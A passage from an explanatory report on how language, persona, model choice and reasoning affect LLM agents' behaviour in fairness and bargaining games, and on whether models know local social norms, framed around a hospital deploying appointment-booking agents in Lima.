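A language, a persona or a model is not a culture. In Bicchieri's definition, a norm belongs to a population whose members have expectations of one another, and a Spanish prompt doesn't create such a population. It makes the model draw more on Spanish text, which comes from some twenty countries. Switching languages may also change less than it seems to. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often worked through a problem in English although the question was in another language.

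A persona relies on what the model has already learned about that kind of person. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) presents software for running games between LLM agents in several languages. In one trial with two agents, the one given the identity of Adolf Hitler consistently betrayed its partner, while the one given the identity of Mahatma Gandhi consistently cooperated. The models seem to have used what they had learned about the two men. An agent that plays a nurse from Lima will presumably use what the model has learned about Peruvians, which may be wrong or out of date.

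Models from different countries may also differ in their training text, size, fine-tuning and use of reasoning, and any of these could change how they share. Companies in the same country also build very different models. When Han and colleagues rescaled the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, the steadiest and the least steady of their five models both came from American companies.

The hospital still needs these comparisons because it will run its agents in Spanish and may change suppliers. If the agents treat patients differently in Spanish, that matters whatever the cause, but the difference wouldn't show that Spanish-speaking societies have a different norm.

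### Choosing a principle of justice

Deck and colleagues changed both the language and the model in one experiment, which they adapted from a study of people by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who described their study in *Choosing Justice* (1992), had turned a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls into a laboratory experiment. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it.

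The participants chose between the same four principles for distributing income as the agents did later. An invented example with three possible societies shows how the principles differ:

| | Lowest income | Average income | Highest income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Society A** | $15,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| **Society B** | $13,000 | $24,000 | $40,000 |
| **Society C** | $6,000 | $28,000 | $60,000 |

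Maximising the lowest income, the principle closest to Rawls's own view, leads to A. Maximising the average leads to C. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of $12,000 leads to B, because C's lowest income is below that. Maximising the average with a cap of $20,000 on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes leads to A. A guaranteed minimum of $14,000 would also lead to A, and one of $5,000 to C, so two groups can agree on having a minimum and still want very different societies.

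Frohlich and Oppenheimer recruited 34 groups of five university students. Each student first worked alone, ranking the principles, studying what they meant for sample distributions, taking a comprehension test and then ranking the principles again. In each of the four practice rounds that followed, the student picked a principle, and a random draw then placed the student in one of five income classes. The student received $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income and learned what the payment would have been under the other principles.

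The five students then discussed the principles for at least five minutes and tried to agree on one. They knew that more money was at stake than before, but not which distributions they would face. An agreement had to be unanimous, and a secret ballot confirmed it. If a group failed to agree, a random draw determined what its members earned.

### Translating the experiment for agents

Deck and colleagues replaced the students with groups of five agents. They copied some features directly, such as the information about incomes, and call this literal translation. Other features had no counterpart in software, so they had to write down rules that the students had never needed. They call this "explicitation". They made such choices at each of their four layers:

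| Layer | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | People able to follow the task | Three versions of Gemini 2.5, and in later runs three Chinese and three other US models |
| **Agent** | Their own personalities and memories | An instruction to behave like college students, and a memory of limited length |
| **Interaction** | Free discussion with no time limit | Turns in random order, for ten rounds by default |
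| **Workflow** | Spoken instructions, a comprehension test and cash | Written prompts, no comprehension test and a bank balance that nobody could spend |

They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Other differences from the original are less obvious. The agents could not propose principles of their own, whereas the students could, although none of the student groups came up with a new one. Each agent also received a prompt to assess its strategy in private before speaking.

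The choice of language, persona or model might affect the result. A researcher who kept adjusting these until the agents behaved as she hoped could report almost any norm. Deck and colleagues call this practice "translation hacking", and ask researchers to justify every choice and test how much the result depends on it. They tested the language and the model this way in their own experiment.

### What the groups chose

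The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle. The language comparison used Gemini models like those in the main run.

| | Students | Agents, main run | English | Mandarin | Spanish | Other US models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest average with a minimum** | 23 | 29 | 30 | 27 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| **Highest minimum** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| **Highest average** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
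| **Highest average with a cap on inequality** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **No agreement** | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| **Groups** | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 33 |

Both the students and the agents in the main run chose the guaranteed minimum most often, so a claim about which option is most common carries over from students to agents. A claim about how often it is chosen carries over less well, because 68 per cent of student groups and 88 per cent of agent groups chose it. Part of that gap comes from groups that never agreed. Among those that did, 85 per cent of student groups and 97 per cent of agent groups chose the guaranteed minimum. Individual agents' final rankings also moved closer to the group's decision than the students' did.

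Leaving out the deadlocked groups changes the language comparison even more. The guaranteed minimum then won in all 30 English groups, 27 of 28 Mandarin groups and 17 of 19 Spanish groups. So the lower rate in Spanish came almost entirely from groups that reached no agreement.

A tester could therefore make two different level claims about the same data. The claim that groups adopt the principle about as often in Spanish as in English clearly fails, but it comes much closer to holding if it covers only the groups that reach agreement. She should decide beforehand which claim she means. For the hospital it is probably the first, because agents that share a rule but can't reach a decision in 15 of 34 cases would leave many patients without an appointment.

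It is unclear whether the rate observed in English carries over to Mandarin. With 34 groups in each language, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 points higher in Mandarin to 26 points higher in English. Chance could explain the observed gap, but that isn't evidence that the two rates are the same.

The deadlocks in Spanish have several possible explanations. Spanish-language agents' rankings were more varied at the start and stayed so throughout the discussion, so the difference didn't arise only from how they argued. The limit on rounds may also have stopped some groups before they could agree. Or the agents may have misunderstood something in the Spanish text, which is hard to rule out because Deck and colleagues dropped the comprehension test as redundant, reasoning that well-designed prompts ensure that agents understand.

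### Is it the country or the model?

Support for the guaranteed minimum was 18 points lower with the Chinese models than with the other US models, but this gap could be due to chance. The difference in support for the highest minimum is harder to attribute to chance. The claimed ordering holds among the Chinese models by a margin of one group.

The leading principle's share was 24 points lower among the other US models than among the Gemini models in the main run. That gap is larger than the one between the other US models and the Chinese models. Comparing Gemini only with the Chinese models would have shown a 42-point gap, all of which might have been attributed to country. Support for the highest minimum fits a national difference better. None of the Gemini groups chose it, compared with four of the other US groups and 14 of the Chinese groups.

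Even that isn't strong evidence about the country. Each set contains three models, and the counts don't show whether one of them accounts for most of the difference. The sets also differ in other ways. For example, one US model is Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI built for programming, and another is a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B set to reason at length. A fairer test would use many models from each country and match them for size and reasoning.

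### Bargaining in Indian languages

Groups of agents in a discussion can deadlock, but language might matter less when two agents simply haggle. Sinha and colleagues had pairs of different models play three bargaining games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They used four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all released in 2024 or earlier, and ran 4,320 games. These were the main differences from English:

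| Game | What the agents did | Result in the Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Ultimatum** | Divided 100 units | They accepted fewer offers in Gujarati (84%) and Punjabi (87%) than in English (93%), and opened with lower offers in Punjabi |
| **Buy-Sell** | Bargained over a price | Prices didn't clearly differ, but bargaining took longer in Punjabi |
| **Resource Exchange** | Traded two kinds of goods | They traded about 19 units instead of 16, for almost the same final payoffs |

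The effect of language depended on the game. A tester who used only the Buy-Sell game would have concluded that language hardly affects who gets what, while one who used only the ultimatum game might have expected agents using Gujarati to reject more deals in other games too.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the Indian languages make bargaining less stable when agents compete over a fixed amount, and lead to more exploration when both sides can gain. But the Buy-Sell game also divides a fixed amount, and there the agents reached a deal slightly more often in the Indian languages (99 to 100 per cent of games) than in English (97 per cent). The evidence for the proposed pattern is therefore mainly the contrast between two games, which differ in many other ways.

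The comparison with English has another weakness. The experimenters wrote all their instructions in English, but for the Indian languages they added a sentence telling agents to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. The English baseline had no such sentence, so some of the differences may come from the extra instruction rather than the language. In the Resource Exchange game, agents traded nearly the same amount in all three Indian languages and much less in English, as we would expect if the instruction had an effect.

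However, the instruction can't explain the low opening offers in Punjabi, which averaged 38 units, compared with 43 in Gujarati and 45 in Hindi, because agents in all three languages had received the same sentence. Punjabi also had the lowest opening offers when Sinha and colleagues repeated the ultimatum game with three other versions of the prompt, one of them written in the language of the game. The proposer's success rate in Punjabi varied more with the wording. The proposer came out ahead in 71 per cent of decided games with one version, but in only 52 to 57 per cent with the others.

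Averages across models can also hide an effect of language. In the Buy-Sell game, the average seller gained about 7 units over its lowest acceptable price in English and 8 in Gujarati. But GPT-4o gained 19 to 20 units as a seller in English and only 13 to 17 in Gujarati. The difference between models was larger still, with GPT-3.5 gaining less than 1 unit in English.

Sinha and colleagues warn that none of this is evidence about how people, including Punjabi speakers, negotiate. The low offers in Punjabi reflect patterns the models learned from text. A company that uses these models can still learn something about its agents from the offers.

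### Models that reason before answering

Changing the model can change behaviour far more than changing the language, even when both models come from the same company. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with models that do not, using models from four companies. Each model played every game 100 times, always in English. The table gives the result without reasoning first, then the result with reasoning.

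| Company and models | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off and on) | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

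The reasoning model gave or cooperated less in all twelve comparisons, although a few of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The claim that reasoning reduces giving and cooperation therefore held for both the US companies and the Chinese one, but the size of the reduction varied. Reasoning nearly eliminated cooperation in Google's models and barely affected it in Anthropic's.

A tester could easily mistake the effect of reasoning for a difference between American and Chinese models. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 never did, but two American reasoning models also cooperated rarely, o1 16 times and Google's model three times. Reasoning isn't the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only three times without it. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of country of origin, the tester has to compare models with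 the same reasoning setting.

Different models from one company may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested a single model with and without written reasoning steps. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when they made it write out 15 steps first. GPT-4o chose the content of the steps, and in one trial the last of five steps was to ensure its self-interest. The effect may therefore depend on what the model reasons about as well as how long it reasons.

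The effect of reasoning on punishment varied by developer. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models generally punished unfairness less. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less when a partner hadn't cooperated with them, but more when someone had harmed a third party. A hospital that knew only that "reasoning makes models selfish" couldn't predict whether its agents would report another agent that broke the rules.

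The models Li and Shirado tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and training has changed since, so the hospital shouldn't rely on these percentages for a current model. The experiment still gives the hospital a good reason to state the reasoning setting in its claim, along with the model's version and date.

### When two prompts set different tasks

Comparisons between languages assume measurement equivalence, meaning that a task measures the same thing in each language or population. If the Spanish prompt describes a slightly different game from the English one, the agents may play differently even if they follow the same norm.

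FAIRGAME shows how translating prompts can go wrong despite some care. Buscemi and colleagues wrote prompts for two games in English, translated them automatically into French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese, and had native speakers edit the translations. In February 2025 they ran both games with four models. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents generally received lower penalties in English. The researchers suggest that "linguistic or cultural differences" may have made the game harder to interpret in languages such as French and Arabic.

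Han and colleagues later used the same prompts and found a fault in the Arabic and Chinese versions, which describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximise a reward. If a selfish agent follows that instruction and reads the penalties as rewards, the two options swap roles, and it will choose Option B, which the experimenters count as cooperation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 per cent of agents are selfish and 30 per cent are cooperative in both English and Arabic. In English they all understand the game, so 30 per cent choose Option B. In Arabic, half of them take the numbers as rewards. Among these, the selfish 70 per cent choose Option B and the cooperative 30 per cent choose Option A. The measured rate of cooperation in Arabic is then:

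(0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 50%

The experimenter would see a gap of 20 percentage points between the languages even though the agents' dispositions were identical. Running more games wouldn't help, because each new game would have the same fault.

Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as "five distinct stimuli" and don't interpret the differences between them as cultural. A cultural interpretation would be hard to support anyway, because the most cooperative language varied from model to model. Agreement between models would also be weak evidence of a cultural effect. In FAIRGAME's other game, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, agents were more cooperative in French with every model, but the models were all given the same French text, so its wording could be the reason.

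The contradiction in the Arabic and Chinese prompts doesn't explain all the high penalties. Buscemi and colleagues also found high penalties in French and Vietnamese, and Han and colleagues report no such contradiction in those prompts. No one knows how many agents misread the Arabic and Chinese prompts.

Some comparisons are still valid when a translation is faulty. Han and colleagues changed the size of the penalties within each language and kept the wording fixed, so they can still say that behaviour in Arabic changed with the size of the penalties. They can't attribute a stronger reaction in one language than in another to the language itself, because the contradictory goal in the faulty prompt may matter more at some penalty sizes than at others. A tester with a faulty prompt can therefore report whether behaviour under that prompt changes with the penalties, but she can't compare levels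 of behaviour across languages.

An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), goes further and concludes that language sometimes has as strong an effect as the model. It compares only English and Vietnamese, so the fault in the Arabic and Chinese prompts doesn't affect its result. But its description of the game contains a similar confusion. It treats 10 as the best payoff and 0 as the worst, which would make Option A the cooperative choice, yet it labels Option A as defection. This may be only a slip in the write-up, since FAIRGAME's English prompt states penalties, but it shows that even researchers who know the game well can mix up the two readings.

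### Making the prompts comparable

**Back-translation** would probably have caught the fault in FAIRGAME. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the Arabic prompt back into English, and the tester compares the two English texts. "Maximise your reward" would stand out beside "minimise your penalty". A native speaker who only edits the Arabic for fluency could easily miss it, because the sentence is good Arabic.

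Back-translation doesn't catch every difference in meaning. A translator could use either *justo* or *equitativo* for "fair" in Spanish. Both can translate back to "fair", but *equitativo* more strongly suggests an even distribution, so an agent that reads it might give more weight to equal waiting times and less to urgency.

One reason to use several translations per language is to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording. Suppose three independent English versions of the hospital's prompt lead agents to put the sicker patient first in 84, 88 and 92 per cent of cases. If three Spanish versions give 44, 50 and 56 per cent, the languages differ by much more than the versions within each language. If the Spanish versions give 50, 78 and 86 per cent, the low first result is more likely due to that version's wording than to Spanish. The English prompt needs several versions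 too, because the original is only one way of describing the task.

The tester should also run **comprehension checks** in each language. For a game, she can ask what each player receives for every combination of choices, and whether a higher number is better or worse for the agent. For bookings, she can ask which patient is more urgent and what happens to the one who doesn't get the slot. She should ask these questions in separate runs, as with questions about expectations.

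Buscemi and colleagues found that their models knew the classic games well and even recognised a prisoner's dilemma disguised as a story about survivors of a plane crash. A model can know all this and still misread a number in a particular prompt, so testing its general knowledge of the game isn't enough. If agents pass the check in 98 per cent of English runs and 80 per cent of Spanish ones, the tester should fix the Spanish prompt before comparing any norms.

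Finally, she can separate language from society by **crossing the two**. Agents can read about a clinic in Los Angeles or one in Lima, and either description can be in English or Spanish. All four prompts should name the city and tell the agent which language to use, so that no condition has an extra sentence. The invented results below show how often the agents put the sicker patient first:

| | English prompt | Spanish prompt |
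|---|---|---|
| **Clinic in Los Angeles** | 90% | 72% |
| **Clinic in Lima** | 88% | 70% |

Switching from English to Spanish lowers the rate by 18 points in both cities, and switching from Los Angeles to Lima lowers it by 2 points in both languages. A tester who compared only the English prompt about Los Angeles with the Spanish prompt about Lima would find a 20-point gap and might call it cultural. The full table suggests that most of the gap comes from the language or the translation.

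With three translations in each language, two cities and reasoning on or off, the hospital would have 24 conditions for each model it might use. Testing them all is affordable for simple decisions. Han and colleagues spent less than 160 dollars on 12,000 ten-round games, including games with a sixth model they left out of their main results. Bookings with tools will cost more per run, so the hospital could test all 24 conditions with short questions and repeat only those with the most different results in a copy of its booking system.

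The remedy depends on whether the language or the city lowers the rate. If it's the language, the hospital can revise the Spanish prompt, or keep the agents' instructions in English and use Spanish only for messages to patients, and then test again. If it's the city, better translation won't help, and the hospital has to find out whether people in Lima would want their clinic to give less weight to urgency or whether the model's output misrepresents what they want.

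## Comparing the agents with the people of the new setting

The hospital has to ask people in Lima what they want, because it can't find this out by studying its agents. If their answers differ from what the agents do, the model may not have learned the local norm correctly, or it may have learned the norm but not apply it. Or people in Lima may follow the norm among themselves but want something else from a machine. Describing the norm in the prompt will help if the model hadn't learned it correctly, but could make the mismatch worse if people want something else from a machine.

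### Do models know the local norm?

Eriksson and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge against the ratings from the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the name of a society and a scenario, such as arguing at a party, and asked what average rating people there would give it. Each model answered five times for each of 150 scenarios in 90 societies.

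The models made the societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the societies' average ratings, a measure of their spread. The models' estimates were spread only 43 to 49 per cent as widely as the survey results. Some of the survey's spread is due to chance, because a typical average comes from only 54 people, but correcting for this raised the figures to just 47 to 54 per cent.

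The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more tolerant of a given behaviour. Averaged over the scenarios, the correlation across societies between their estimates and the survey results ranged from 0.23 for Claude to 0.33 for Gemini. Because the survey contains some noise, even estimates that matched every society's true average would have reached a correlation of only about 0.90.

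Yet the same estimates look good within a single society. Across the 150 scenarios, they correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 in the average society. This invented example, on the study's scale from −2.5 to 2.5, shows how a model can do well within societies and badly between them:

| In a waiting room | Society A, people | Society A, model | Society B, people | Society B, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
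| **Reading** | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| **Phoning** | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Shouting** | −1.8 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

In both societies, the model ranks the three behaviours in the same order as people do, its estimates are within half a point of people's ratings, and the correlation between them is above 0.99. But people in Society A are more tolerant of all three behaviours than people in Society B, whereas the model estimates that they are less tolerant of each one.

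A model can score well in any country by predicting what people in general think, because ratings differ far more between scenarios than between societies. Almost everyone, for example, prefers reading to shouting in a waiting room. A developer who compared the agents only with Peruvian data could therefore report a high correlation and conclude that the agents have learned Peruvian norms. To check, the developer should also compare the Peruvian data with the model's estimates for another country, such as Norway. If those fit just as well, the high correlation is no evidence that the model has learned anything specific to Peru.

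The models' estimates matched the survey much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey across societies at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that people tend to object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences over vulgarity, which would give models more text to learn from. They consider this explanation provisional because the study covers only 15 behaviours. None of the 15 is about who should be served first. If norms for waiting lists are more like norms for talking than for kissing, the hospital can expect the model to be poor at predicting how they differ between countries.

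### Prompts in the local language

Asking in the language of each society's survey helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the average correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also spread out more, recovering 22 to 69 per cent of the missing variation.

More variation doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate, however. The researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in English and in each country's own language. When Claude was prompted in English, the spread of its estimates across the four countries was 41 per cent of the spread in the survey. In the countries' own languages, it was 80 per cent. But a one-point difference in the survey went with a difference of 0.40 points in Claude's estimates in English and 0.41 in the countries' own languages. The second figure should have been clearly larger if the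 extra variation had matched the real differences.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner test because their ratings differed on the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference, in English or in Arabic. Likewise, a hospital can't expect its agents to reflect the differences between Lima and Madrid just because they are prompted in Spanish.

Models weren't neutral when the prompt named no society. Three models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But in the survey itself, the ratings of between 3 and 23 other societies were closer to these estimates than Americans' ratings were. An agent without a stated location may therefore apply a rough idea of American norms that many Americans would not recognise.

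Most of the models were poor at judging how norms had changed. In 26 societies, a survey some twenty years earlier had asked about many of the same scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right in 46 to 52 per cent of scenarios, whereas always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right in 56 per cent. Gemini was right in 65 per cent.

Some of these errors could come from the survey, which used convenience samples with an average age of 28. But its national results on belief in God and two other values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of representative surveys. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students, who made up most of the sample, raised its average correlation across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30.

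### Unstable measures of cultural alignment

Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match those of people from a given culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys that measure it, and none held up well. Results changed with how the survey presented the questions, a model's agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on others, and prompting a model to take a culture's perspective had erratic effects.

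The study of everyday norms gives an example of this instability. Using 30 of the scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues compared their usual prompt, which asked the models to predict how people would respond, with a direct question about how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society. Gemini had the highest correlation across societies with the usual prompt and the lowest with the direct question, while GPT-5.4 went from last to first. All the correlations were between 0.21 and 0.31, so small changes were enough to reverse the ranking.

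The general findings depended less on how the questions were asked. Every model underestimated the differences between societies with both prompts and when answering on a scale from 0 to 100. This is fairly strong evidence that these models know too little about cultural differences, but a supplier's claim that its model is the best aligned with Peru could depend on how the supplier asked the questions. The hospital should ask for results from several question formats, and on issues that the supplier didn't use to choose its prompts.

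### Do agents act on what they know?

A model that can predict what people in Lima would say may still follow a different rule when it books appointments. To test how agents act, researchers can have them play the same games as people from a particular society and compare the choices. González Bonorino and colleagues did this for six small-scale societies, using what they call synthetic cultural agents. For each society, their software searched the web and GPT-4 wrote a short profile from the results. They then gave GPT-3.5 the profile and told it to answer as a typical member of that society.

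The agents played the dictator and ultimatum games. They answered yes or no to 11 possible divisions, 100 times each, instead of naming an amount. The divisions ranged from giving nothing to giving everything. The table compares some of their answers with published results for people. "Low offers" are those of 10 to 30 per cent.

| Society | People's average gift as dictators | Agents that agreed to give nothing | Offers that people rejected | Low offers that agents rejected |
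|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hadza** (Tanzania) | 20–30% | 7% | 24% | 77% |
| **Tsimané** (Bolivia) | 41% | 21% | 0% | 68% |
| **Orma** (Kenya) | 40–50% | 11% | 4% | 72% |
| **Machiguenga** (Peru) | No data | 20% | 5% | 54% |
| **Aché** (Paraguay) | No data | 3% | 0% | 73% |

González Bonorino and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that the agents' behaviour "qualitatively" resembles that of people. Among people, Hadza dictators gave much less than Tsimané dictators, but the Tsimané agents agreed to give nothing three times as often as the Hadza agents. People's rejection rates cover all the offers they received, so they aren't strictly comparable with the agents' rates for low offers. Still, the Tsimané people rejected nothing, even when offers were low, while the Tsimané agents rejected two-thirds of low offers.

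One ordering did carry over. The Hadza rejected more offers than the Machiguenga, and the Hadza agents rejected more than the Machiguenga agents. The Hadza agents also rejected more low offers than the Tsimané agents, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The dictator results have a more basic problem. Across all six societies, the agents rejected 97 per cent of the divisions, including 587 of 600 equal splits. The sixth society was the Yanomami of the Amazon, for whom there are no published experiments. Their agent accepted a division only 4 times in 1,100, and González Bonorino and colleagues read this as a sign that it was closer to pure self-interest than the others. But a selfish dictator would agree to keep everything, and the Yanomami agent did so once in 100 tries. Rejecting almost every possible division doesn't reveal a preference about sharing. The model may have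 misinterpreted the prompt, which asked about giving "at most" a certain amount.

Statistical tests confirmed that the agents' answers depended on the society, which is evidence that the profiles had an effect, though possibly in the wrong direction. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the agents' high rejection rates might reflect recent changes, such as greater contact with markets, since the profiles draw on current web pages. This is possible, but only new experiments could distinguish it from a plain error. The researchers also acknowledge that most of the pages were by Western writers and came from sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*.

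### Have the models already seen the results?

If the agents had matched people closely, it would have been unclear whether they were predicting behavior or repeating published results. The ultimatum results for the Machiguenga appeared in 2000 and those for the fifteen societies in 2001, so GPT-3.5's training text may have included them. The web searches could also have found pages describing the experiments. González Bonorino and colleagues report no check for either. A model that repeats a published average isn't predicting how people in that society would behave, so its answers may be wrong as soon as the game changes.

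In this case memory can't have contributed much, because the agents would have rejected far fewer offers if they had been copying the published results. Memory is a bigger concern when a newer model does well. A tester can ask the model in a separate run what earlier experiments in the society found, but a wrong answer wouldn't rule out that the results influenced it. Using unpublished data is safer. González Bonorino and colleagues say the ideal test would be to run the agents first and then carry out the experiment with a population that nobody has studied, as with the Yanomami.

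The hospital can do this cheaply by asking a panel of patients and staff in Lima to choose between pairs of invented patients, and keeping their answers off the internet. Suppose the panel puts the sicker patient first in 90 of 100 pairs, but the agents, told only that the clinic is in Lima, do so in 70. The tester can then describe the panel's choices in other pairs to the agents and rerun the test. The described pairs have to be different from the tested ones, or the agents could copy the answers. If the agents now put the sicker patient first in 88 pairs, they probably lacked knowledge of the local norm. If they do so in only 71, more information about Lima is unlikely to help, and the cause may be the harness or a conflicting instruction in the prompt.

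### What people expect of AI agents

Agents may disappoint local people even if they do exactly what a local person would do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used Krupka and Weber's method, which rewards participants for matching the most common answer. In the United Kingdom, 1,153 people rated 11 ways a dictator could divide £10 with a stranger. For half of the participants, the dictator was a person, and for the other half, a person had left the decision to an LLM.

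People rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both cases. But they rated eight of the 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving £7, as less appropriate when an LLM made them, by 0.10 to 0.21 points on a scale from −1 to 1. There was no clear difference when the LLM gave £8 or more.

Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people object more to stinginess in an LLM than in a person. This explains part of the result, since ratings fell more for splits below half than for those above. However, the rating for the equal split, which nobody would call stingy, fell about as much (0.20 points) as the rating for a gift of £3 (0.18). People may also dislike leaving such a decision to a machine at all.

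A second experiment asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They rated it 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half if it came from an LLM rather than a person, but about equally appropriate to reject a low offer from either. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that an LLM acting for somebody shouldn't be too generous with that person's money. By this standard, Mistral's advice to offer 9 out of 10 dollars would be a mistake even if it avoided a rejection.

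People also seemed willing to let an LLM enforce fairness. Their ratings didn't clearly change when an LLM, instead of a person, rejected an offer on somebody's behalf. There may still be a small difference, but the experiment was large enough that a difference of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely for any offer.

These results may not apply directly to the hospital. The participants all came from two rich Western countries, Britain and the United States. The British rated one game and the Americans the other, so a difference between the games could also be a difference between the countries. In both games the LLM acted for one of the two players, whereas the hospital's agents act for the hospital and divide appointments among other people. The results also concern what people call appropriate, which may differ from how they treat a machine.

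### How people treat AI agents

People's treatment of AI agents may depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States from an earlier study. Some participants played a game in which the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. Other participants played a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant played once, for real money, with either a person or an "AI agent".

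The table shows how often people cooperated. For the trust game, it covers second players who knew the first player had just trusted them.

| | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, United States** | 75% | 34% |
| **Trust game, Japan** | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, United States** | 49% | 36% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, Japan** | 41% | 42% |

Americans were much more willing to exploit a cooperative AI agent than a cooperative person. In the trust game, low expectations of the agent can't explain this, because the agent had already cooperated. In both games, people who had exploited an AI agent reported much more guilt in Japan than in the United States (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). This fits the idea that people in Japan are more likely to apply ordinary norms of reciprocity to AI agents, though the experiment can't establish that guilt caused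 the difference in behavior.

Karpus and colleagues write that the tendency to exploit AI agents is "absent in Japan", but their data support a weaker conclusion. When they combined the games, counting only those prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation, cooperation in Japan was 69 per cent with people and 61 per cent with AI agents. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The evidence is better that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

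The agent was also very simple. Its choices were random draws that matched how often people had cooperated, although the researchers told participants that it was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do. The Japanese data are from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so today's patients may behave differently.

The finding matters for the hospital because the same agents can produce different results when people treat them differently. Suppose there are 20 early appointments for 100 patients, of whom 20 are in severe pain, and the agents allocate the appointments at random among those who report severe pain. If 4 of the other 80 patients exaggerate, 24 people compete for 20 places, and a patient in severe pain has an 83 per cent chance of getting one. If 20 exaggerate, the chance falls to 50 per cent. The agents follow the same rule in both cases, and a test with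 invented patients who always tell the truth would miss the problem.

It is uncertain whether patients would lie more readily to an agent than to a receptionist. In the experiments, nobody was hurt when the AI agent lost, but a patient who exaggerates may push a sicker person down the waiting list. Karpus and colleagues mention research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its winnings went to a human. Reminding patients that other people are waiting might therefore reduce exaggeration, and the hospital could test this before changing the agents.

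### Is agreement with local people the right standard?

If the panel in Lima gives less weight to urgency than the agents do, it isn't obvious that the hospital should change the agents to match.

The main argument for following local norms is that people rely on them. If everyone expects the clinic to serve patients in order of arrival, a woman who started queuing at five in the morning has a reasonable complaint when an agent gives her place to somebody who came at nine. Even if another rule might be better, the hospital should have warned her. Local people also have to live with the results, unlike the company that wrote the prompts. Refusing to adapt would also favour one culture, since models seem to fall back on their own version of American norms when the prompt doesn't name a country.

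However, a widely accepted norm can still treat some people badly. Where people allocate goods by rank, an agent that follows the local norm perfectly will put the poorest patients last. An agent that copied the antisocial punishment seen in some public goods experiments would penalise people for cooperating. The people harmed by such norms may be too few, or too used to being treated this way, to change a panel's average.

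The argument for common minimum standards is that they would protect patients in every country, without patients having to win their neighbours' agreement. The standards could forbid agents to take bribes, lie to patients about which appointments are free, rank people by ethnicity, or leave an emergency waiting because of a local custom. But whoever writes them may mistake their own customs for universal ones. A developer in California may think it obvious that relatives should never book on a patient's behalf, although in many families a daughter arranges her parents' care. A short, specific list of serious wrongs is easier to defend than a full set of rules for running a clinic.

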